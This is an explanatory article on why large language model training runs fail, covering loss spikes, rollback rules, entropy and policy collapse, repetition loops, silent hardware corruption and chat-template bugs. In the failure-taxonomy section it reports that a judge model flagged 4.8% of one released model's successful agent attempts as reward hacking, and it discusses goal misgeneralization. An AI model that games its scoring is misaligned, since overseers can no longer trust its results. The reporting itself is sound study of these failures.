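# What goes wrong in large neural network training runs: divergence, collapse and degenerate outputs

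## How large networks are trained and what counts as failure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives useful outputs. For a large language model this takes weeks or months on many processors, and it can go wrong at every stage. The error that training should reduce can jump and stay high. During reinforcement learning, a model can lose abilities it had at the start. A finished model can repeat one sentence until it reaches its output length limit, give nearly the same answer to every request, or skilfully pursue a goal nobody asked for.

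The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models has published an unusually full record of such training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six language models, with roughly 0.9 to 375 billion weights, and the team released their training logs along with the models.

### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (250,624 tokens in all but the smallest K2-Horizon model). The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

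$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature, which the user sets. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", and the network gives "mat" a logit of 2, "sofa" 1 and "roof" 0.

| Temperature | mat | sofa | roof | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

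The last column shows entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and at most $\ln 3$, about 1.10, for three tokens. Temperature changes entropy without changing the weights, so a user can undo its effect at once. Training can also lower entropy, but it does so by changing the weights.

Normally the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding, conventionally called temperature 0, always takes the most probable token ("mat", here). Its output can still vary between attempts, even though it involves no random draw. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, used greedy decoding but had to fix the number of questions processed together at 128, because its generation software,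 vLLM, gave different outputs for the same input when that number changed.

### Loss, gradient and the Adam optimiser

The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For next-token prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word was "mat", the loss at temperature 1 is $-\ln 0.665$, or 0.41, and if it was "roof", the loss is 2.41. Training averages this loss over a large batch of text. Towards the end of its first phase of pre-training, the largest K2-Horizon model had an average loss of about 0.9, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the right token. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of 12.4.

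For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps in pre-training, each on a batch of about 34 million tokens. The software saved a checkpoint roughly every 250 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the optimiser's internal state, from which the team could restart after a fault. Restarting from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one is called a rollback.

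The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest rule multiplies every gradient by the learning rate. Large runs more often use Adam or a variant of it, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most common choices. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out the method, it keeps two running averages for every weight. With $g_t$ as the gradient at step $t$, they are

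$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

and

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

so each step moves an average a small part of the way towards its newest value.

The average $m_t$ tracks the recent direction of the gradient, and $v_t$ tracks its recent size. Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which Adam corrects by computing $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The weight $\theta$ then moves by

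$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Because the update divides $\hat m$ by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, making every gradient a hundred times larger would leave the step the same. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so the weight moves by almost exactly $\alpha$. Later steps stay near $\alpha$ if the gradients keep pointing the same way and are smaller if the gradients keep changing sign.

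Kingma and Ba show that $\alpha$ roughly bounds the step, with an exception for a weight whose gradient has been zero for a long time and then suddenly is not. Such a weight moves by $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ learning rates. With their default settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, that is 3.2 learning rates. The K2 Team used $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which averages squared gradients over roughly the last 20 steps instead of the last 1,000, and the same surprise then moves the weight by only 0.45. (The team's optimiser was AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights a little at each step.)

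### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pre-training uses the next-token loss on an enormous body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. This stage supplies most of a model's knowledge and uses most of the computing. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The K2 Team followed pre-training with what it calls mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses longer and more carefully chosen documents.

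Supervised fine-tuning shows the model worked examples, such as instructions with good responses, and trains it to reproduce them. This teaches format and procedure well but is weaker on judgement. Verma fine-tuned a model on records of experts using a search engine, who searched again whenever the first results were poor. The model wrote tidy queries, but when its first search on a real question returned mediocre results, it answered without searching again.

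In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and a scoring procedure grades them. The model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over the next token or action. A rollout is one complete attempt, and the reward is its score, which might come from a unit test, a check against a known answer, or another model. Training then makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less probable.

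A score of 0.7 could be a triumph on a hard question or a poor result on an easy one, so the update needs something to compare it with. The advantage is the amount by which an attempt did better or worse than expected. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

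$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all answers score alike, a side effect discussed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A correct answer gets about +2.6 if it is the only one among eight, but +1 if half the answers are correct. This can be useful, since the lone success may be on a hard problem.

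If all the answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from them. The K2 Team discarded such groups. In Verma's first run, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task and every attempt failed. Verma advises fine-tuning first so that some attempts succeed. The K2 Team reversed this order for its largest model. It trained five separate specialist copies with reinforcement learning, merged them, and then used supervised fine-tuning to fill the gaps that testing had revealed.

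### Divergence, collapse and degenerate output

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss above its recent level, from which the run may or may not recover. Divergence is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover without intervention.

The loss spikes in *BioMatrix* (2026), a model of biological sequences, molecular structures and ordinary language, were harmless. The loss recovered within a small number of steps without intervention, and checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike performed about equally well on held-out data. The largest K2-Horizon model, by contrast, went from a loss of about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of its first phase. Uniform guessing would give a loss of only 12.4, so the model was assigning high probability to wrong predictions. Restarts from the latest checkpoint mostly hit another spike at nearly the same step, and the team got past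 that point after rolling back about 3,500 steps.

The K2 Team's standard response to a loss spike was to resume from a checkpoint. Once a team has done that, nobody finds out whether the loss would have come down by itself, so it is unclear whether the spike counts as divergence.

"Collapse" has several meanings. Policy collapse is a lasting fall in a policy's reward or competence during reinforcement learning. The definition includes competence because reward can hold steady while competence falls. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy so steep that the model's attempts become nearly identical. GRPO depends on differences within each group of attempts, so learning then stalls. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers when many would be valid. Model collapse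 is a decline over successive generations of models, each trained on the outputs of earlier ones.

Degenerate output is text that is obviously useless, whatever the task. The most common form is the repetition loop, in which the model repeats the same text or reasoning step without making progress. A training run can have a normal loss curve and still produce a model that does this. The K2 Team added a short extra training stage to its models with 3.7 billion and 7 billion weights because of this problem.

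### Three kinds of failure

The terms divergence, collapse and looping describe symptoms. They don't indicate whether the bad behaviour forms a coherent pattern, which matters a good deal when deciding how far to trust a model.

An incoherent failure serves no consistent objective and often changes from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected many times and got a different response on nearly every try. Sampling again often fixes this kind of failure. A diverged network is an extreme case of incoherent failure.

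A systematic failure without a goal is a repeatable error or habit that involves no planning towards an outcome. Early mid-training data for K2-Horizon included conversations using tools that were undeclared or had been declared under another name. Models trained on that data often called tools that did not exist. These calls benefit no one, and retrying does not remove the habit because it comes from the training data. The team responded by writing stricter checks on the data.

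Competent misdirected behaviour is the skilled, consistent pursuit of an outcome the developers did not intend. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but missed the coin. They separately counted attempts in which the agent died or got stuck, which they called failures of capability. Both outcomes score zero, so people have to watch the agent to tell them apart. More varied training helped in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

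The categories "incoherent" and "agentic" don't cover every failure, because a model can make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. Habits like the imaginary tool calls fit neither category. Hägele and colleagues use roughly this division when they ask whether models fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess". They measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between repeated attempts. But their own example of consistent error is a tendency to pick one particular wrong option in a multiple-choice test, which requires no goal.

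Consistency, then, rules out the incoherent kind and does not establish misdirected competence. For that one wants to see behaviour adjust to circumstances so that the same outcome still comes about. The CoinRun agent meets this standard up to a point, since it gets round enemies and obstacles on its way. (Someone could still reply that "keep moving right" is a habit with good reflexes. The boundary is not sharp.)

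Which kind of failure is most frequent can depend heavily on what is counted, as K2-Horizon shows. Numerical instability is rare if one counts only training runs that ended without a usable model, since all six models reached release. But it is very common if one counts incidents. The pre-training logs of the largest model contain 40 rollbacks and 376 spikes, including spikes on stretches that the team later discarded.

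Counting outputs gives yet another picture. The team tested the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. At the end of mid-training, 12.9% of attempts contained a loop of repeated interrupt or exit commands, and after supervised fine-tuning under 1% did. In the released version, however, another model acting as judge flagged 24 of 500 successful attempts (4.8%) as reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring to earn a high score instead of doing the intended task. That audit left out the 212 failed attempts, so it cannot be used to rank the three kinds of failure even for this one model. A tally of released models would list a model under all three kinds if it had a single recorded case of each. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts runs, incidents, outputs or released models.

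## Detecting loss spikes and deciding when to roll back

Training loss fluctuates because every step uses a different batch, and some batches are harder to predict than others. Anyone monitoring a run needs a rule for telling a spike from this normal variation, and then has to decide whether rolling back is worth the training it would discard.

### Measuring a spike

The K2 Team counted the spikes in its logs with a detector it had devised for its previous model, a 70-billion-weight network described in *K2-V2* (2025). At each step $t$, the detector takes the median loss $m_t$ over a window of recent steps, as long as 1% of the whole run. It also takes the median distance between the losses in that window and their own rolling medians, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD and written $D_t$ here. The score $z_t$ then tells how unusual the current loss $L_t$ is:

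$$z_t = \frac{L_t - m_t}{1.4826\,D_t}, \quad \text{where } D_t = \underset{s\ \text{in window}}{\text{median}}\ \lvert L_s - m_s \rvert$$

For normally distributed noise, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so $z$ is roughly the number of standard deviations above the recent level. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike episode starts when $z$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z$ stays below 2 for three steps in a row.

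At one step in the first phase of pre-training, the largest K2-Horizon model had a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) was 0.008, then $z = 0.18 / (1.4826 \times 0.008)$, or about 15. With the same baseline and MAD, any loss above about 0.95 would start an episode, and the loss would have to stay below about 0.91 for three steps to end it.

The detector uses medians because a large spike would distort an average. If a window of 2,000 steps contains a single loss of 18, the median and the MAD barely move, but the standard deviation jumps from about 0.012 to about 0.38. Scored with the standard deviation, the loss of 1.07 would get about 0.5 and pass as normal.

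### Watching a run as it happens

The team calculated these scores with hindsight, using the path that led to the final model as the baseline. During training it used a cruder monitor with fixed thresholds. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the last 35 minutes of losses for ten consecutive steps all above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it resumed the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps, since a checkpoint saved during the spike might already contain the damage. A looser test, with five steps above 0.95 and one above 0.99, triggered only a notification. The one-step jump to 1.07 would meet neither condition.

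A fixed threshold works for only one range of loss. When the largest model moved to a new data mix for its second phase, its average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, and it still averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps. A floor of 0.97 would have excluded very little in that phase, and the K2 Team warns that the thresholds need retuning whenever the loss range shifts. A $z$-score computed during training would adjust automatically, but a slow enough divergence could also raise its baseline.

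Some problems also don't show up in the training loss. Partway through mid-training, the 3.7-billion-weight model lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. Regular benchmark tests are therefore useful, but one bad result is not a good reason to roll back.

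The *Marin 32B Retrospective* describes the opposite case, from an open project that trained a 32-billion-weight model. Late in the run, the training loss shifted and never returned to its old level, but the loss on held-out text did not change. The team traced the shift to poor shuffling, which had grouped similar documents together. Comparing the two losses can therefore prevent an unnecessary rollback.

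An early warning would be more useful than any of this, and the obvious signal to try is the gradient norm, the size of the gradient across all the weights. The K2 Team tested it on the largest model, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Including gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction.

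That is almost no warning, because a first-phase spike began only about once every 2,500 steps on the path to the final model, and multiplying those odds by 1.9 gives about once every 1,300. The rise may also be part of the spike itself. Marin found that large gradients typically came before its spikes, and that unusually large weight updates came before the large gradients. This is consistent with the K2 result, because looking back from spikes leaves out the large gradients that no spike followed. A few steps' notice can be enough for software that limits updates automatically, but it is too short for an engineer to act on.

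### The K2-Horizon record

When a run resumes from a checkpoint, it repeats the steps after that checkpoint. The accepted trajectory is the steps that led to the final model, and erased branches are the abandoned attempts. In the table, a rollback means a rewind of more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

| Model | Accepted steps | Episodes, accepted | Episodes, erased | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
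|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The number of spikes in a run is a poor guide to how many rollbacks it will need. The 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes on its accepted trajectory and needed one rollback, while the 32B model had 100 and needed 13. Most spikes are brief. Half of the 375B model's accepted episodes in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer.

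The table also shows that the data doesn't determine the spikes independently of the model and its settings. The 7B and 32B models saw the same batches at every step, yet the 7B model had about five times as many episodes. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and their totals were 226 and 33.

In the figures for erased branches, a spike that recurs on every replay is counted each time, so one stretch of training can add dozens of episodes. Of the 375B model's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. The deepest rollback went back 4,217 steps and discarded about 141 billion tokens of training, or 2% of the first phase.

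### How far to rewind

*K2-V2* gives the usual rule. If checkpoints are $I$ steps apart, a run that spikes at step $t$ resumes from

$$t_{\text{rollback}} = \left\lfloor \frac{t}{I} \right\rfloor \times I$$

With $I = 250$, a spike at step 199,538 sends the run back to step 199,500, only 38 steps earlier. The rule failed repeatedly at this point in the 375B model's first phase. After the original jump to a loss of about 18, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again, all within five steps of one another. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the replay got past this point. Four later resumes from step 199,500 also got past it, presumably because the replay had saved a new checkpoint there.

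The run soon spiked again near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. It resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that point.

One rollback had to go back 3,500 steps and another 500, and the log doesn't show a distance that would always work. Repeated failures were a more useful signal. When a run fails twice at almost the same step, a third attempt from the same checkpoint will probably fail too, so it makes sense to go back further each time. Parallel processors don't always round their sums identically, so a longer replay may help by giving the weights more time to drift onto a slightly different path. The K2 Team did not test that explanation.

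The team set no limit on automatic retries so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint. Forty attempts seem wasteful, since a limit of two or three retries, followed by an alert, would do the same job.

Deep rollbacks also require keeping old checkpoints. The K2 Team deleted most of theirs over time to save space, but kept roughly one every 5,000 steps.

### When spikes come

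The vast majority of spikes in *K2-V2* came in the first 40% of training. In the five larger K2-Horizon models, the share was between 43% and 67%, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly. Only the 0.9B K2-Horizon model, at 91%, resembled K2-V2.

The K2 Team suspects that the learning rate affects how often spikes occur. K2-V2 and the 0.9B model both used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, while the five larger models held it at its peak throughout pre-training. If a high learning rate makes spikes more likely, lowering it would make later spikes less likely.

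This is plausible but unproven, because nobody trained the same model under both schedules. The 0.9B model also differed in size, vocabulary and length of training, and K2-V2 used different data.

Mid-training offers only mixed support. The 375B model's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the first stage and stayed there. Its spikes became much milder, and only two of the twelve episodes scored above 6. But three rollbacks in 57,000 steps is a rate of 5.3 per 100,000, no better than in the second phase of pre-training. (With so few events, the difference means little, and the data and document length had changed as well.)

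### Waiting

The case for doing nothing is strongest when a spike is short. Large runs usually clip the gradient, scaling it down so that its norm never exceeds a limit, commonly 1.0. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an earlier 65-billion-weight model from the same family, short spikes tend to come with very large gradients, so clipping keeps their effect small. In that run, spikes lasting more than 100 steps included some gradients small enough to escape clipping. Those spikes damaged the model, and the team rolled back.

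*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) makes the same distinction between narrow and wide spikes for a model with about 300 billion weights. Narrow spikes had minimal effect, while wide ones sometimes pushed benchmark results close to random guessing. The K2-V2 team also rolled back only for wide spikes, having seen them hurt performance on later tasks.

A spike's height matters less than whether the loss returns to its old level. Marin tolerated many spikes in its 32B run because the loss recovered quickly. A later one, which its report *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* calls the "Bad Spike", was small in absolute terms but left the loss on a higher plateau. Such a plateau is a good point to stop waiting for the loss to recover. *BioMatrix* compares held-out loss at checkpoints from before and after a spike, a check that takes little compute and is easy to copy.

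Sometimes the loss never recovers from a spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss stayed high after a spike no matter how long training continued. An unattended run would have kept using processors without converging.

### Restarting from the latest checkpoint

When a spike lasts too long to ignore, restarting from the latest checkpoint before it is usually the best first step. This takes little extra compute, and it can be enough if the spike depended on something that happened by chance in that attempt. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that faulty processors can also cause spikes. Moving the job to healthy machines should eliminate those.

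If the spike returns at the same step, the team can either roll back to an even earlier checkpoint or change the training recipe. Rolling back further leaves the recipe unchanged, which makes it attractive when spikes are rare, but it only delays the problem when they keep recurring.

### Skipping data

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) lists skipping the batches around a spike, rewinding, and adjusting the learning rate among the makeshift remedies used in earlier large runs, such as that of Google's language model PaLM.

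Sometimes the data causes the spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of a run to abnormally repetitive text, including sequences of one repeated token. The same run had regular downward jumps in loss, 16 in each phase, because duplicate documents were at about the same position in each of 16 blocks of data. Jumps at regular intervals are a good reason to inspect the data before changing the model.

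More often, the search for a cause fails. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that loss spikes in its chemistry models could not be traced to particular examples. The spikes appeared with several ways of splitting the input into tokens, but not in networks with fewer than ten layers.

Chen and colleagues tested skipping batches on a model with 162 million weights, using high learning rates to provoke spikes. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier state of the optimiser, but this only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

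At the peak of one spike, the worst prediction had a loss of 610. The model had to complete "Command" with "ery", to make "Commandery". Replacing "Command" with a comma lowered the loss on the same target to 12.7. The text was unremarkable, so the fault probably lay in the state of the model. The model in these experiments had no adjustable scaling in its normalisation layers. Adding that scaling greatly reduced such spikes in five matched pairs of runs, so the result may apply less to models that already have it.

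*Every FLOP Counts* reports more success with a gentler version. When the training software detected a spike, it skipped the update and randomly reinserted the data into later batches. If the spike persisted, it also lowered the learning rate for the affected step. Benchmark scores then improved consistently through training, but because the team used these measures together, it's unclear how much skipping contributed. Returning the data later is still a sensible precaution because it avoids losing data that didn't cause the spike.

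### Lowering the learning rate or changing the model

A lower learning rate makes every update smaller, which should help if the steps are too large for the shape of the loss around the current weights. The best-known example is Meta's OPT-175B. Whenever the loss diverged, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022, *OPT*) lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, which allowed training to continue. Early in the run, they also cut the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3.

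OPT was trained with 16-bit numbers, so its software multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor to stop small gradients from rounding to zero. When training diverged, this factor crashed towards zero and the activations in the final layer grew. The team therefore looked for a checkpoint to restart from where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink. Modern runs may not use such a factor, but it is still useful to check a checkpoint's health before resuming from it.

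A lower learning rate slows learning. *K2-V2* reports that at rates below about 1% of the peak, the overall size of the weights stopped changing, which the team took as a sign that training had stalled. If spikes are rare and rollbacks work, rolling back is better than permanently slowing the run.

Sometimes these measures are not enough. Marin tightened its clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2, limited unusually large updates, and skipped the worst steps. The spikes became milder but continued, and by step 80,000 they were unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimiser's internal state stopped them for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimiser also failed.

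The team finally kept the weights from step 80,000 and added QK-Norm, an architectural change that normalises some of the signals in the attention layers, where the network relates tokens to one another. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. By then the run had used 2.7 trillion tokens, so keeping the weights took far less compute than starting again.

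### What a published loss curve leaves out

A loss curve normally shows only the training steps that were kept after any rollbacks. The curve in *K2-V2* explicitly excludes the stretches discarded in restarts, but the accompanying histogram of spikes includes them. A smooth curve may therefore come from a stable run or from an unstable one in which engineers rolled back the spikes.

The final loss curve can hide most of a run's spikes. In the 375B K2-Horizon run, the two phases look similar on the accepted trajectory, with 83 and 71 spike episodes, but including the branches erased by rollbacks raises the totals to 267 and 109. The final curve also omits an excursion that began at step 84,114, in which the loss climbed to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run resumed from step 82,001, and the replay was smooth.

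Token counts can also omit failed recovery attempts. Marin's total excludes about 20 billion tokens spent on them, though Marin does disclose this. Anyone planning a similar run needs the full logs to plan for such losses. Besides the K2-Horizon logs, they can consult Zhang and colleagues' published OPT logbook and the *LLM360 K2* team's records of its two worst spikes.

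## Ruling out hardware, software and serving faults

A defective chip can corrupt the gradients, a mistake in data preparation can train the model on the wrong tokens, and a bug in the serving software can make a sound model produce gibberish. These faults are worth ruling out before changing the training recipe, because rolling back or lowering the learning rate may not fix them.

### Crashes and hangs

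Large models usually train on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), and most hardware faults stop the job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training Meta's model with 405 billion weights on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error.

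Meta's newer record, from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, has a larger share of numerical faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 37 of 678 interruptions (5.5%) as numerical faults, compared with 1.4% for silent corruption in the Llama 3 log. The two shares aren't strictly comparable because the newer category also includes NaN errors ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0). Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to just seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

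A crash usually wastes time without harming the model, because the run resumes from a checkpoint. The symptom doesn't always reveal the cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses in one month of the company's large jobs to engineers' own code, and the rest to infrastructure. Infrastructure also caused 21 of 26 hangs and three of four NaN incidents.

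### Silent data corruption

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detection system that found 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours of production training, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The rate in the Llama 3 log is about one per 3.5 million. At these rates, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident every 8 to 15 days, and probably more often, since the figures include only detected corruption.

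*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* examined how corruption affects a model, using 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. They made the calculations fully deterministic, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention layers' forward calculations were wrong, while some machines made no errors in that test. The effect on the gradient was small, with an error of at most 5.1% of the true gradient's size when the researchers reset the weights to the healthy values after every step.

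Without those resets, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy machines during pre-training, although the loss curves stayed nearly identical. The drift is not necessarily harmful. It was similarly fast on most machines, despite large differences in how often they made errors, which suggests that a small disturbance was enough to change the course of training. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines also performed about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, and their outputs differed no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order.

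In one fine-tuning run on a faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end, and the model scored zero on a reading-comprehension test where the model trained on a healthy machine scored 90.8%. Two other faulty machines caused spikes earlier in the same task, but those models recovered. Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty machine, so the effects were more visible than they would be if that machine were running alongside thousands of healthy ones.

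Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied a much larger sample by simulation. They derived error patterns from the design of an Nvidia H100 chip and reproduced them on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 small training runs. Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Faults that occurred in at most 1% of steps had no detectable effect on perplexity.

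Some of the remaining runs drifted or ended with a worse loss without ever producing a NaN or a spike. Coarser number formats made failures more obvious. For the smaller model, 41.9% of runs in an 8-bit format crashed and 0.5% finished with altered perplexity, compared with 16.7% and 11.0% in the 16-bit format FP16. Some models with almost normal perplexity still lost accuracy on language tests. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is sound, though these models had at most 355 million weights.

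### Signs of a corrupted step

A computer stores a number roughly as a set of digits and an exponent that sets the number's scale. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped individual bits during matrix multiplication and found measurable harm only from flips in the exponent. Flips during the gradient calculation did the most damage. The gradient norm, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and $10^{19}$ in some runs and became infinite in a few.

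Gradient clipping limits the harm, but it fails when the gradient norm is infinite, because the scaling factor (the limit divided by the norm) becomes zero. The step then loses the gradients from every GPU, including the healthy ones, and the optimiser updates the weights using momentum alone.

Faults in the forward pass mostly had brief effects in these experiments, although one kind produced sudden, enormous attention scores. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a more lasting effect when faults hit the calculations used to produce those scores. An abrupt jump in the scores is a good reason to suspect hardware, because they normally change smoothly.

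Large gradients alone are not, since ordinary instability causes them too. Altenbernd and colleagues therefore combined them with the size of the weight update, $R_t$. They flagged a step when

$$\lvert R_t - R_{t-1}\rvert > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during warm-up, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient norm, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.05$, a rise of 1 in the gradient norm requires a change in update size 20 times the average, while a rise of 100 requires only twice the average.

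The software then recalculated the flagged step. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, faults had raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recalculation brought it back to 3.26. Detection slowed training by about 1%. The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers switched the fault off during recalculation, whereas a permanently defective unit could repeat its error.

Engineers can sometimes trace a hardware fault by inspecting the weights. In one case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 consecutive weights, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty machine by working out which one held those weights. A bad learning rate would be unlikely to damage only such a small block.

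Testing the chips separately is less reliable. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking on accelerators already known to be defective. That is one per 1,090 hours, so an hour-long test would usually miss such a chip. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the faults in ByteDance's production system.

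### Masks, templates and end-of-text tokens

Software mistakes are often easier to find, because they tend to affect every example in the same way. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures that users reported when fine-tuning or running open models, found the same root causes across model families. It is therefore better to check the tools those families share before checking the architecture.

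The loss mask, the chat template and the end-of-text token deserve particular attention when checking data handling. The loss mask marks which tokens count towards the loss, normally those in the response but not the user's request in supervised fine-tuning. The chat template is the fixed layout that uses special tokens to show the model who wrote each message. The end-of-text token signals to the software that the response is complete.

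| Fault | Typical signal | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The mask excludes every token | Loss is zero or NaN from the start | Count the tokens that contribute to the loss |
| The mask includes the user's messages | Loss looks normal, but the model sometimes writes the user's part | Print only the counted tokens as text |
| The target is the current token instead of the next one | Loss falls almost to zero implausibly fast | Line up inputs and targets for one short example |
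| Training and serving use different chat templates | Good test scores in the training software, but poor answers or stray role names in use | Compare the token numbers that both systems produce for one conversation |
| The model never learned the end token, or the server ignores it | A good answer, then unrelated text up to the length limit | Look up the end token's probability after a complete answer |

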